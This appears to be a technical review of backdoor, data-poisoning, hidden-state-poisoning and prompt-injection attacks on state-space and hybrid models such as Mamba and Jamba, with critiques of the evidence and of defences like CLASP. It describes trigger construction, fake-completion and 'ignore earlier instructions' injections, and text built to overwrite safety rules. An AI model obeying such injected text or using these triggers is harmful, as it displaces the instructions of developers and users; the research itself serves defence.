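| 150 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 40.0 |

With 150 swaps, the attack worked about twice as often on ViT as on VMamba. With fewer swaps, the two were much closer, and MLP-mixer did slightly better than either.

Other results from Nagaonkar and colleagues suggest that VMamba's advantage over ViT does not extend to SSMs in general. When they used several source classes instead of one, the attack succeeded on 58 per cent of images with VMamba and 71 per cent with ViT, but on 78 and 76 per cent with two other Mamba-based designs. The advantage also depends on the attack. On a sound dataset, three older attacks worked less often on VMamba than on ViT, but the row-and-column attack reached 96 per cent on VMamba and 92 per cent on ViT.

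A separate study found vision SSMs about as robust to backdoors as vision transformers. The two findings can both be true, because an architecture can resist some triggers and not others, so the ranking depends on which triggers researchers test. *BadScan* also compared VMamba with the other architectures on older attacks, but all three members of Nagaonkar's team are among its four authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

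### Local and distributed triggers

Wu and Zhang attribute the resistance to forgetting. A trigger confined to one patch changes the state once, and each later step shrinks that change. They argue that a faint pattern spread over the whole image avoids this because every patch adds more of it.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose that the trigger adds an amount δ to a channel at each of N patches and that each step keeps a fraction a of the channel's content. At the end, the channel holds

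δ(1 + a + a² + ⋯ + aᴺ⁻¹) = δ(1 − aᴺ) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.9 and N = 196, the total is about 10δ, while a single patch that adds δ 100 steps before the end contributes only 0.00003δ. About 90 per cent of the total comes from the last 22 patches. The distributed trigger works because it is repeated through to the end of the sequence, and its early patches add almost nothing to the final state. The equivalent in a text would be an instruction repeated on every page rather than only on the first.

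To build the trigger, Wu and Zhang measure which spatial frequencies in an image affect the model's errors most, and make a faint noise pattern from those. Their attacker controls the whole training process. Besides teaching the model the attacker's label, the training minimises

‖g(x′) − hₜ‖²

where g(x′) is the final state for an image with the trigger and hₜ is the average final state for ordinary images of the target class. A triggered image thus ends up in a state that looks like that of a genuine member of the class.

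The attack succeeded on more than 99.5 per cent of images with both Vision Mamba and VMamba, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But it did equally well on ResNet-18, and it reached 98 to 99 per cent on MambaOut, a version of the architecture without the SSM, so a distributed trigger evidently doesn't need a recurrent state to work. Wu and Zhang argue that forgetting protects a model against a local patch but doesn't stop a distributed trigger. The high success rates show that the second claim is right. Testing the first would require the same attacker to train the same model on a local trigger and vary its position, and Wu and Zhang report no such test.

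Their comparison with the row-and-column attack cannot replace that test. The 40 per cent they list for VMamba comes from attackers who poison some of the training images, whereas Wu and Zhang's attacker also changes the training objective. For ResNet-18 they list 68.8 per cent, the figure for 80 swaps, but the same attack reached 96.2 per cent with 150 swaps.

Results on the sound dataset give only weak support to the idea that forgetting protects VMamba. If it does, VMamba's advantage over ViT should be larger for a small fixed patch than for a trigger that covers the whole input. The advantage was 17 points for BadNets, which uses a patch, and only 6 for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole input, so these two attacks fit the explanation. But it was 20 points for R-Fool, which imitates a reflection and so also tends to cover a large area. Three attacks on one dataset are too few to settle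 the question.

Among other defences, Wu and Zhang tried shuffling the patches before the model processed them. Their attack still succeeded 99.85 per cent of the time, so this backdoor hardly depends on the order of its parts. Shuffling reduced the success rate of an older attack on the same model by only about five percentage points.

### A backdoor in the scanning code

In *BadScan*, by Deshmukh and colleagues, the attacker alters the model's architecture so that it checks each image for a trigger and, if it finds one, scans the patches in a different order. The weights were trained on the usual order, so the change leads to a wrong answer. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer, because the new order is not tied to a particular class.

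This backdoor survives retraining, which is unusual. If the victim discards the weights and trains the model again on clean data, the new model still contains the altered scan. Someone who reads the code could find it, as with the counting module that Ding and colleagues added to BERT. The backdoor persists as program logic that checks the current image, so the state doesn't have to store the trigger.

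### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who controls some of the training data can also damage an SSM's memory without using a trigger. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, proved that a single added example can do this even if its label is correct.

In the theorem, a small SSM called the teacher produces the correct labels, and a larger one called the student learns from them. The student has d channels and adjusts only their decay factors a₁, …, a_d. The teacher has one channel that never forgets (a factor of 1) and another that forgets at once (a factor of 0). The student should therefore end with one factor near 1 and the rest near 0, and it will then be correct on sequences longer than those in training too.

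Suppose that the only training example is a sequence of length κ that starts with a 1 and continues with zeros. Fitting it requires

a₁^(κ−1) + ⋯ + a_d^(κ−1) = 1

Many combinations of factors satisfy this equation, but from suitable starting values near zero, one factor takes off before the others and training finds the right solution. Now the attacker adds a second sequence, with its 1 in the last place but one. The correct label adds the requirement

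a₁ + ⋯ + a_d = 1

The correct solution also fits the new example. But this example increases all the factors from the start, so none of them grows alone, and training can settle on a wrong combination that fits both examples perfectly. The student then makes errors on longer sequences.

The theorem guarantees only a tiny error, about 0.001 for d = 8 and κ = 7, but Slutzky and colleagues measured larger ones. On a scale where a model that always outputs zero scores 1, adding such sequences raised the error from 0.0013 to 0.050 in the theorem's setting, and from 0.19 to 16.6 when the student also learned its other coefficients. The poison changes how long the model retains any input, whereas a backdoor such as Yang and colleagues' trains it to retain one particular signal.

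They also attacked S4, a predecessor of Mamba, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They picked ten test images in advance and added 2,500 correctly labelled training images with imperceptible noise to the 45,000 originals. The model's accuracy on the ten test images fell from 80 per cent to zero. Following their theory, they concentrated the noise in the last 3 per cent of each sequence, but note that other patterns might work as well.

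The theorem covers only models with fixed coefficients and decay factors that start near zero. Developers usually initialise modern SSMs to retain information for longer, and Mamba's decay factors depend on the input, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

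## Text that overwrites what the state held

An attacker might also damage a recurrent model's memory without changing its training data, by writing text that produces small decay factors and so overwrites what the state held. Le Mercier and colleagues call this *hidden-state poisoning*. Unlike an early-planted trigger, the attacker's text doesn't need to persist, because the attack works by destroying earlier content.

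The earlier content might be a developer's instruction, a user's document or an instruction that another attacker planted, since the update rule treats all earlier content alike. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that a poisoned agent could lose a safety rule, an access restriction or a note that a passage is confidential. But their main experiments test whether a model loses facts, so the effect on instructions is an extrapolation.

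### How a few tokens can displace old content

The simplest case is a state of a single number, for which *Mamba* gives the update

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. Suppose that the state is 5 after one document and −5 after another, and that the same three tokens follow, each with g = 0.9 and x = 1. The first state goes from 5 to 1.4, 1.04 and 1.004. The second goes from −5 to 0.4, 0.94 and 0.994. The two documents left states 10 apart, and after three tokens the difference is 0.01.

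Le Mercier and colleagues generalise this. Suppose that every token in the trigger multiplies old content by at most r, where r is below 1. After L such tokens, at most a fraction rᴸ of the old state remains. Let H be the size of the old state and m the largest contribution that any of these tokens can write. If the attacker puts the token with that contribution last, it outweighs the remains of the old state as soon as rᴸH < m, which means

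L > ln(H/m) / (−ln r)

If the old state is ten times as large as m, this takes 2 tokens for r = 0.3, 22 tokens for r = 0.9 and 2,302 tokens for r = 0.999.

Every token shrinks old content in Mamba, so r is below 1 for benign text as well as malicious text, and any sufficiently long text would eventually satisfy the inequality. An attack needs r to be small enough for a short trigger to work. The proof doesn't show that a trained model's vocabulary contains tokens with a small r in every layer.

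Overwriting the whole state is hard because r has to cover every channel, including the slowest. The slowest Mamba-2 heads that Chen and colleagues measured lost less than 0.3 per cent of the first token over 8,000 tokens, so no single token in that text can have removed more than that. To empty those heads, a trigger would need tokens that remove far more. Le Mercier and colleagues note that an attacker on Mamba-2 must also shrink many heads at once, although a small decay factor clears a whole head. One of the Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues studied has 56 layers with 128 heads each, so a trigger could empty most of the heads and still leave traces of early text in the rest.

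Le Mercier and colleagues tested the argument on Mamba's first layer. They built six-token triggers one token at a time, each time trying 1,000 random tokens and keeping the one that brought the state after the document and trigger closest to the state after the trigger alone. The best of 100 runs reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, and the remaining gap shrank roughly exponentially from the second token on, as the bound predicts. The triggers were gibberish, and the search requires access to the model's state, which an ordinary user does not have.

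At a similarity of 0.997, the part of the state at right angles to the trigger's own state can still be about 8 per cent as long as the whole. That part could hold information from the document, and later layers might use it. The experiment therefore shows that six tokens can dominate the first layer's state, but not that they erase everything else in it.

Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, attacked the decay factors more directly and caused much larger failures. The attack used gradients to find text that minimises the largest decay factor. The factor fell from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy fell by 42 to 53 percentage points on tests of recall, long documents, mathematics and coding. At 0.98, 82 per cent of the old content remains after ten tokens, compared with about 0.001 per cent at 0.32. Bonetto also reports that accuracy drops sharply when the factor is near 0.90, from above 80 per cent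 to below 30.

These results fit the contraction argument, but Bonetto's account of the models' normal memory is puzzling. Bonetto describes memory collapsing from millions of tokens to dozens, but a largest factor of 0.98 would already halve old content every 34 tokens. The attack also requires access to the model's weights, so it is weak evidence of what someone could achieve with a plausible sentence in a document.

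### A test of whether facts survive

To test plausible sentences, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25. It contains 120 abstracts of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, with two true-or-false questions about each. They chose recent papers so that the models would not know the answers from training. Each prompt contains the target abstract, a trigger, up to six unrelated abstracts and the questions, in that order. The abstracts average 261 tokens, so up to about 1,570 tokens of other text separate the trigger from the questions.

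The seven triggers are in ordinary language, and writing them requires no access to the model. One is a plain order to ignore earlier instructions. Others imitate a model response reporting memory loss, or a system message about an error or spam.

The skill score is

max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so guessing should give about 0 and a perfect record gives 1. Some prompts also include a warning at the start, a reminder just before the questions, or both. The table gives the score without a trigger and the average over the seven triggers, calculated from the scores in the newest version of the paper.

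| Model | Added instructions | No trigger | Average with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | none | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Mamba | reminder | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| Mamba | warning | 0.192 | 0.120 |
| Mamba | both | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| Pythia | none | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Pythia | reminder | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| SmolLM3 | none | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba | none | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Mamba-2 | reminder | 0.117 | 0.133 |

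Mamba's score falls by 63 per cent when the prompt has no added instructions, and by 37 to 43 per cent in the other three versions. Le Mercier and colleagues emphasise the larger figure, which they give as 62 per cent. Mamba's right answers fall from about 149 out of 240 to about 131. Each of its scores is based on 240 answers and so has a standard error of about 0.06. A difference between two individual scores may be chance, but the average with triggers is lower in all four versions.

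Pythia was meant to be the matched transformer, with the same number of parameters as Mamba (2.8 billion), context window and training data. But it could hardly do the task even without an attack. Its four scores without a trigger average 0.026, while guessing on 240 questions would average about 0.03 because the score counts results below chance as zero. An attack could hardly lower Pythia's scores, so its apparent improvement under attack doesn't show that attention protects earlier text.

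SmolLM3, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, by contrast answers almost every question correctly, with or without a trigger. This shows that a small transformer can withstand these sentences, but SmolLM3 has had instruction training and Mamba has not. Its near-perfect scores could also hide a partial loss of information. We therefore can't tell from these three models how much of Mamba's decline is due to recurrence. Measuring that would require a transformer that is trained in the same way as Mamba and scores well above chance but well below 1.

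### A scoring fault and some revealing controls

A fake spam alert used as a trigger lowers Mamba's accuracy only from 61.5 to 59.7 per cent. Earlier scores wrongly showed it as a complete success because of an error in the software that extracted the answers. The software removed the prompt from the model's output by counting characters, and for triggers of this form the count was off by one. This cut the first letter from each answer, so "True" and "False" became "rue" and "alse" and were marked wrong. Scoring accuracy under this trigger as zero would have raised the fall on prompts without added instructions from 63 to 73 per cent.

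The same letter was missing in tests of several transformers, and also with a harmless message that told the model to consider all the information. The newest version of the paper corrects the benchmark scores, but the fault had already misled an automated search in which another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, proposed triggers and used their scores to try to improve on them. Of the 146 triggers it explored for Mamba, 38 seemed to work only because of the missing letter.

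The most effective of the other 108 triggers lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, from 59.2 to 51.7 per cent. It imitated an answer that said the earlier content had been deleted as unsafe. A version that said the content was safe and permanently stored still lowered it by 5.4 points. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the format of a fake answer does more harm than the message to forget.

Their own list of scores is less consistent. It pairs three of the original triggers that imitate an answer with versions that have the same format but the opposite message, for example that the model will remember everything. The three triggers average 0.103, their opposites 0.164, and four unrelated sentences, such as one about a lighthouse, 0.165. In these cases the message seems to account for almost the whole effect. However, the difference is only about 3 percentage points of accuracy, so chance could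 explain some of it.

Whether the trigger's format or its message matters more affects how to interpret a lower score, because two different causes would lower it in the same way. The contraction argument depends on the step sizes that the trigger's tokens produce, which need not follow the meaning of the sentence. Alternatively, the facts could still be in the model's state, and the model could do worse because it is continuing a conversation in which it has apparently lost its memory.

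### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

The seven triggers have no clear overall effect on Mamba-2. Its scores range from 0.058 to 0.267, the highest coming from the fake spam alert, and their average is slightly above the score without a trigger. Mamba-2 had only about 134 right answers out of 240 to begin with, so it is nearly as poor a starting point as Pythia.

The automated search did find triggers that remove this small advantage over guessing. Of 95 triggers tested on Mamba-2, 37 scored zero, far more than chance would produce if the triggers had no effect, although many were close variants of each other. Fake answers were again the most effective, and they didn't have to mention forgetting. One about the weather lowered the score to 0.017.

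A model could score zero even if its state still held the abstract. Half of the questions have the answer "true", so a model that gave the same reply to all of them would score zero. A fake answer could cause this by changing what kind of text the model predicts next. Le Mercier and colleagues regard the collapse as evidence that Mamba-2 is vulnerable to hidden-state poisoning. The collapse shows that a short text can disrupt the task, but not that it does so by erasing the abstract from the state.

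The hybrids resist most of the triggers. Jamba stays above 0.99 under all seven triggers when the prompt has no added instructions. Its attention layers can still read the target abstract in the cache, so one would expect this result even if the recurrent layers had lost the abstract. In Le Mercier and colleagues' other evidence on Jamba, prompt injections succeeded more often after similar triggers.

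Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scores 0.892 without a trigger and between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven triggers. The seventh, a fake spam alert, lowers the score to 0.683. That drop is too large to dismiss as noise if the score is based on a similar number of answers. But the same trigger hardly affected Mamba, and Mamba-2 scored highest with it. If the three models' recurrent layers shared a weakness, their results should have been more similar.

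Jamba collapses under an optimised trigger containing a special token that marks the end of a document. Le Mercier and colleagues used the output of the model's first layer to search for such triggers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. They report that the trigger did not affect instruction-tuned transformers with 3 to 70 billion parameters. At first sight, this looks like the clearest evidence that poisoning also works on a large hybrid.

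This is weak evidence about recurrence, though, because the special token's effect doesn't match whether a model is recurrent. According to the paper, the token also made Pythia collapse, although Pythia has no recurrent state and its score was already low without the token. Mamba-2 and Nemotron both have recurrent layers, and neither did worse with the token. Mamba-2 scored 0.150 with it and 0.117 without it, and Nemotron scored 0.958 with it and 0.892 without it.

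The token's role in training could also explain the collapse. Developers often join unrelated documents into one sequence and separate them with this kind of token. A transformer can learn from this to disregard whatever comes before the token, just as a recurrent model can learn to clear its state there. The same characters may have no special meaning in another model's vocabulary, which could explain why some transformers were unaffected. Le Mercier and colleagues describe the collapse as a mixed failure that probably isn't specific to hidden-state poisoning.

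The scoring fault also casts doubt on Jamba's collapse. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Mamba's score of zero under the bare special token to this fault. The scoring procedure dropped special tokens when it converted the output back to text, which would make the count wrong by the length of the whole marker and could remove a short answer entirely. If Jamba's collapse came from an affected run, the model may have answered normally. This is an inference from the procedure, and Jamba's raw answers would show whether it is correct.

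### Warnings before and reminders after

The warning comes at the start of the prompt and tells the model to ignore any later instruction to forget and to treat all the information as important. The reminder comes after the unrelated abstracts and tells the model to remember the target abstract, identified by title. The warning therefore enters the state before the trigger, and the reminder enters after it.

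The reminder helped Mamba more, raising its average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165, or about nine more correct answers out of 240. It also raised the score without a trigger, but by less than half as much. A title cannot restore details of an abstract that the state has lost, so if the improvement is real, some of the facts must have survived the trigger, and the damage was not as irreversible as Le Mercier and colleagues describe.

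On its own, the warning lowered Mamba's score without a trigger from 0.242 to 0.192 but raised the average under attack from 0.091 to 0.120. When the prompt already contained the reminder, adding the warning lowered both scores. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning makes results worse and suggest that it acts as extra noise. Their conclusion holds in three of these four comparisons, and the differences are small.

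The contraction argument suggests another reason an early warning would be unreliable in a recurrent model. A trigger strong enough to displace the abstract could displace the warning too, since both are older content in the same state. A transformer would keep both in its cache. The SmolLM3 results can't test this, because the model answered nearly everything correctly with or without the instructions.

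### A possible trace inside the model

Le Mercier and colleagues also looked for a sign of poisoning inside Mamba. They measured the length, or norm, of each layer's output vector just after the trigger and compared it with the benchmark score. In layers 28 to 37, larger norms correlated with lower scores. The correlations ranged from −0.91 to −0.97 and were strongest in layer 29.

That strongest correlation depends on the scoring fault. The scores for prompts with the reminder reproduce it only if the fake spam alert is given a score of zero. With the alert's corrected score of 0.275, the correlation in layer 29 is about −0.1. Leaving the alert out gives about −0.94, but from only seven points and in a layer selected because its correlation was strong. The scores for prompts without added instructions, also leaving out the alert, give about −0.66.

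The spam alert raised the norm in layer 29 from 9.49 to 12.06, more than any other trigger, yet in the version with the reminder Mamba scored exactly as well as it did without a trigger. A large norm may therefore indicate unusual text rather than lost information. The norm also discards the vector's direction, as Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) point out in *CLASP*.

Reading the facts back out of the state would test erasure more directly. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover a person's profession, one of 20, from Mamba-2's state after it had read later entries. The profession was easier to recover when a label had marked the person's entry as relevant, and the model also answered better in those cases. Hossain and colleagues' decoder, which reconstructs a whole passage from the state, could also be used for this test. If either method still recovered the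 abstract's content after a fake answer, the trigger would have changed how the model responds without erasing what it had read.

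## Injected instructions in hybrid models

An injected instruction competes with the user's own, and may face less competition if the text just before it has pushed the user's request out of the model's recurrent state. Le Mercier and colleagues tested this idea on Jamba-1.7-Mini, a mostly recurrent hybrid with 52 billion parameters.

### Jamba and two transformers under the same attacks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark for this test in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. The model receives an instruction, such as to label a text message as spam or not, followed by the data. The attacker controls only the data and appends a second task to it. The benchmark's five attacks differ in what comes between the user's data and the injected task. The naive attack inserts nothing, and the escape attack inserts special characters such as line breaks.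 The ignore attack inserts an order to disregard earlier instructions, and the fake completion attack inserts an invented answer so that the user's task looks finished. The combined attack uses all of these.

The measure is the *attack success value*, which is the model's score on the injected task. Le Mercier and colleagues used three of the benchmark's seven tasks: judging sentiment, detecting spam and deciding whether two sentences mean the same. For these tasks, the value is the share of cases in which the model gives the correct label for the attacker's data. It therefore depends on both how often the model obeys the injection and how well it does the injected task. For example, a model that obeys 80 per cent of injections and labels 90 per cent of those correctly scores 0.72.

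| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Ignore | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The value rises by 52 per cent from the naive to the combined attack for Jamba. For the two Llama models, which are transformers, it rises by 27 per cent for the smaller and falls by 39 per cent for the larger. Le Mercier and colleagues regard this contrast as evidence of a weakness specific to SSMs, which attention layers only partly offset.

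The results for the separate attacks make that reading doubtful. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the larger Llama's value falls because of the order to ignore earlier instructions, which lowers it to 0.142 even when used alone. Fake completion, without that order, multiplies the value by about 1.46 in both Jamba and the larger Llama. It is the most relevant trigger here, because fake answers also harmed Mamba most in the retrieval tests, yet its proportional effect is the same on a model with no recurrent state as on the hybrid. The absolute rise is still larger in Jamba (0.223 against 0.126), and the smaller Llama's value drops slightly. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-4, another transformer. Averaged over all pairs of the seven tasks, its value was 0.62 for the naive attack, 0.70 for fake completion, and higher still for the combined attack.

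Even the gap between Jamba and the smaller Llama is uncertain. If the paper's standard deviations describe the nine pairings of three user tasks with three injected ones, and the results are independent, Jamba's rise of 0.253 has a standard error of about 0.07. The smaller Llama's rise of 0.107 has a standard error of about 0.05. The two rises differ by 0.146, with a standard error of about 0.08.

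These figures measure how easily an injection succeeds, not how long its influence lasts. The injected task always comes at the end of the data, immediately before the model's reply, so the distance between the two never varies. If overwriting does explain Jamba's rise, then the user's earlier instruction lost its influence, and an attacker's early instruction would be just as vulnerable to overwriting.

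The three models differ in size and training as well as architecture. Among the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success value. But here the larger Llama was harder to attack, presumably because of how Meta trained it. Isolating the effect of recurrence would require a transformer trained like Jamba, and a harmless text of the same length and format as the trigger to replace it.

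### How a recurrent state can steer attention

Jamba's attention layers can still read the user's instruction in the cache, so overwriting the recurrent state can hide the instruction only if the recurrent layers influence what the attention layers look up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that recurrent layers do have this influence in hybrid models, at least in a simple task. They gave the models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as a fruit and a material, and asked for the value paired with one of the keys.

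In Qwen3.5-9B, which combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, researchers first cut the network off after successive layers. The model could not retrieve the value until they included a particular attention layer. They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the last token only, they copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before that attention layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

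Zeng and colleagues tested whether these recurrent layers shape the attention layer's query or its stored keys. They recomputed the attention with either the query or the keys calculated as if the three layers were missing. The right entry still got the most attention in every prompt when the keys were altered, but in only about half of the prompts when the query was altered. The recurrent layers therefore mainly shape the query.

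Another swap showed that the three layers' recurrent state carried the target of the search. Zeng and colleagues copied only this state, as it stood just before the last token, and let the model process that token itself. This again redirected 99 per cent of the answers. Copying the layers' input at the last token, while leaving their state alone, redirected none.

The same division of labour appeared in Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of a 7-billion-parameter Granite model with Qwen's, using fitted linear maps to connect them. Accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with zero when they removed the layers without replacing them.

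Larger models have more redundancy. Removing the three layers from Qwen3.5-9B cut attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer, but swapping the outputs of five groups together redirected it in 98 per cent of cases.

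Zeng and colleagues did not test injections, so what follows is inference. For an early instruction to persist in a hybrid, the recurrent state might need to keep only enough of a trace to direct a query to the exact text in the cache. Text that disturbs the state could also send attention to the wrong passage, even if the cache is intact.

However, the experiment gives little reason to expect such a trace to last. Zeng and colleagues had the model's answer begin with a phrase that repeats the key, so the state had to carry the target across only a couple of tokens. They also replaced the whole state of the relevant layers, whereas an attacker's text only contributes to a state that the user's question will later update. Finally, they identified the entry to look up by asking about a fruit, but users seldom mention the attacker's instruction in their requests.

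The mechanism fits both of Jamba's results. In RoBench-25 the question comes after the trigger, so it could set a new target for the search whatever the trigger had done to the state, and Jamba answered almost everything correctly. In the injection test the user's instruction comes before the trigger and the attacker's comes after it, so a disturbed state would be more likely to point to the attacker's task. But the larger Llama, which has no recurrent state, reacted to fake completion in the same proportion, so Jamba's rise may have another cause. A test would be to copy Jamba's recurrent states from a run without the trigger into a run with it, leaving the cache unchanged. If overwriting caused the rise, the model should then return to the user's task more often.

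### What attention adds to recall

How much early text a hybrid can use also depends on how its layers are arranged. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 small models on the same 100 billion tokens. Some had only Mamba layers, some had only attention layers that see the latest 2,000 tokens, and some had both. At 430 million parameters, the best hybrid with alternating layers averaged 19.3 per cent on eight recall tests, against 13.7 for the better Mamba-only model. The eight scores of the better attention-only model average 16.3, but the paper lists 12.6, which is the figure for one of the Mamba-only models and looks like a copying error.

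The hybrids' advantage was greatest on the longer inputs, which averaged about 2,500 tokens. At that length, the start of a text can fall outside the attention window by the time the model answers, so some of the benefit may come from recurrent layers carrying early information forward. Lee and colleagues also found that hybrids whose Mamba and attention layers run in parallel generally recalled more from long inputs than those whose layers alternate, while the alternating ones did better on short inputs. Hybrid designs may therefore differ in how long they retain a planted sentence.

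Training also affects recall. Lee and colleagues continued training a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model on texts in which a later sentence restates a fact from an earlier passage. The model's recall score rose by 6.5 points with no change to its architecture.

None of these tests included instructions, malicious or otherwise. A hybrid with better recall would presumably have better access to both an early injection and the developer's instructions, but recall scores don't measure which it would follow.

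### Injection tests on models with similar training

Distilled models allow a closer comparison between architectures because developers train them to imitate an existing transformer. Promptfoo's *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws*, an entry in a catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, lists Llamba-3B, a distilled Mamba-2 model, as less resistant to injected instructions than Llama-3.2, but the research behind the entry is less conclusive.

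*Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models in three groups, matched as far as possible by training data. The first group pairs Llamba-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, and the second pairs Falcon-Mamba-7B with the transformer Falcon-7B. The third has five models with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters: Mamba, Mamba-2, two transformers and a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention.

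They ran four attacks, testing each prompt 25 times. Only latent injection tests prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a passage the model is asked to translate between French and English. The other three try to make a model output terminal control codes, invent software packages, or drift into other text after being told to repeat a word forever.

Many of the prompts were near-duplicates, so Llewellyn and colleagues grouped similar ones into clusters. If S clusters have success probabilities p₁, …, p_S, their estimate for the whole attack is

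(p₁ + ⋯ + p_S) / S

which stops a frequently repeated idea from dominating the result. They treated the number of clusters as unknown and averaged over the plausible values.

The transformers were generally more robust to latent injection, but one of the two in the five-model group was an exception. When Llewellyn and colleagues compared models of similar mathematical ability, those in the middle range with any Mamba-2 component, including the hybrid, appeared the most vulnerable, which supports part of the catalogue entry. However, Llamba-3B was more robust to the repetition attack than Llama-3.2-3B. It also resisted the control-code attack substantially better than other models of similar ability, although the entry lists control codes as a weakness of distilled models.

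There is some evidence that models with Mamba-2 components are more susceptible to injected instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Two transformers trained on the same data differed noticeably from each other. Llamba-3B has different layers from Llama-3.2-3B, but it was also distilled, and distillation could make a model worse at recognizing which instruction to follow. Distilling the same Llama model into another transformer would show how much of the difference comes from distillation. The experiment also did not vary the distance between the injected instruction and the reply.

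### Where the injection comes in the input

Two arXiv searches in December 2026 found no test that compares recurrent models with transformers while varying the distance between an injection and the response. Such a test may exist, but the closest studies in the results vary position or length for other purposes.

Three papers differ on whether injections work better early or late. In *LongPIBench* (2026), moving an injection from the front of the input to the end raised its success in a code-review task from 0.53 to 0.87. In *ToolHazard* (2026), by contrast, agents followed injections more often when they encountered them earlier in a task. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports little variation with the order in which agents read their sources, across 1,440 tests.

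Part of the disagreement may arise because an agent can act on an injection at any later step, which gives early injections more chances to succeed even if their influence fades. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varies which tool's output carries the injection, and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's text appears in any action during the trial. Under that rule, a higher success rate for early injections could reflect these extra chances rather than longer memory. A test of persistence would have to examine one response at a fixed distance from the injection.

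*MINE* (2026) comes nearer to a suitable design. Its benchmark has 694 pairs of short and long inputs built around the same questions, and the long versions average 4,032 words. Comparing the two isolates the effect of length. To isolate distance, one would lengthen only the text after the injection, then run the same inputs on a recurrent model, a transformer and a hybrid. Llewellyn and colleagues' group of five models includes all three kinds with shared training data, but its Mamba and Pythia models have context windows of 2,048 tokens, too short for 4,000-word inputs.

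## Detecting planted influence and clearing the state

An operator can try to catch planted text before it does harm or remove its influence afterwards. Catching it is easiest in poisoned training data, where the same trigger has to appear many times.

### Trigger words in training data

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, Chen and Dai (2020) designed a defence against the kind of trigger sentence they had planted in film reviews a year earlier. The defender has the poisoned data and the LSTM trained on it, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target label and has no data known to be clean.

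Backdoor Keyword Identification scores every word by how much it changes the LSTM's output vector h. For word i in a text of l words, the score is

‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞ + ‖hₗ − h′ₗ‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single entry, and h′ₗ is the final vector when the model reads the text without word i. The first term measures the word's immediate effect and the second how much difference the word still makes at the end. The second term is thus a direct measure of persistence over distance, although Chen and Dai use it only to find triggers. It is also expensive, because the model must reread each text once for every word in it. For 25,000 film reviews averaging 231 words, that means about 5.8 million readings.

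The method keeps the five highest-scoring words from each text. It then ranks these words, favouring those that have a high average score and often appear in texts with the same label, and penalising those that are very rare or very common. Finally, it deletes every text that has the top-ranked word among its five and retrains the model.

Chen and Dai tried six triggers on each of four datasets. In every case the method removed at least 91 per cent of the poisoned texts, and at least 90 per cent of the texts it removed were poisoned. The attack success rate fell from above 92 per cent to between 9.7 and 14.7 per cent on the film reviews, and to below 5 per cent in all but one of the other 18 tests. The remaining successes on the film reviews may be ordinary errors rather than effects of the backdoor. A clean model misclassifies about 13 per cent of these reviews, and with only two labels,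 every such error on a triggered review counts as a success for the attacker.

The method always picks a top-ranked word, even when nobody has poisoned the data. On clean datasets it deleted 0.9 to 6.9 per cent of the texts, and accuracy fell by up to 3.1 percentage points. It also assumes a single backdoor whose poisoned texts share a word. Triggers that use a different word in each text, like some in *BadNL*, would break that assumption.

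### Poisoning text at run time

An attacker who writes into a model's input needs to place the text only once, so a detector can't rely on repetition. Le Mercier and colleagues built CLASP to catch hidden-state poisoning before the protected model reads the document. They made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: one unchanged, one with one or two of 15 attack strings at random positions, and one with harmless strings of the same format at the same positions. The versions total about 9.5 million tokens.

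CLASP runs a document through Mamba and records the output vectors of 26 of the model's 64 blocks at each token. It then measures the vectors' norms, statistics such as percentiles, and 13 entries that are unusually active in attack text. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses the 200 most informative measurements to label each token malicious or benign. It uses no measurements from neighbouring tokens, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise whole strings. CLASP flags a résumé if at least one token scores above a threshold.

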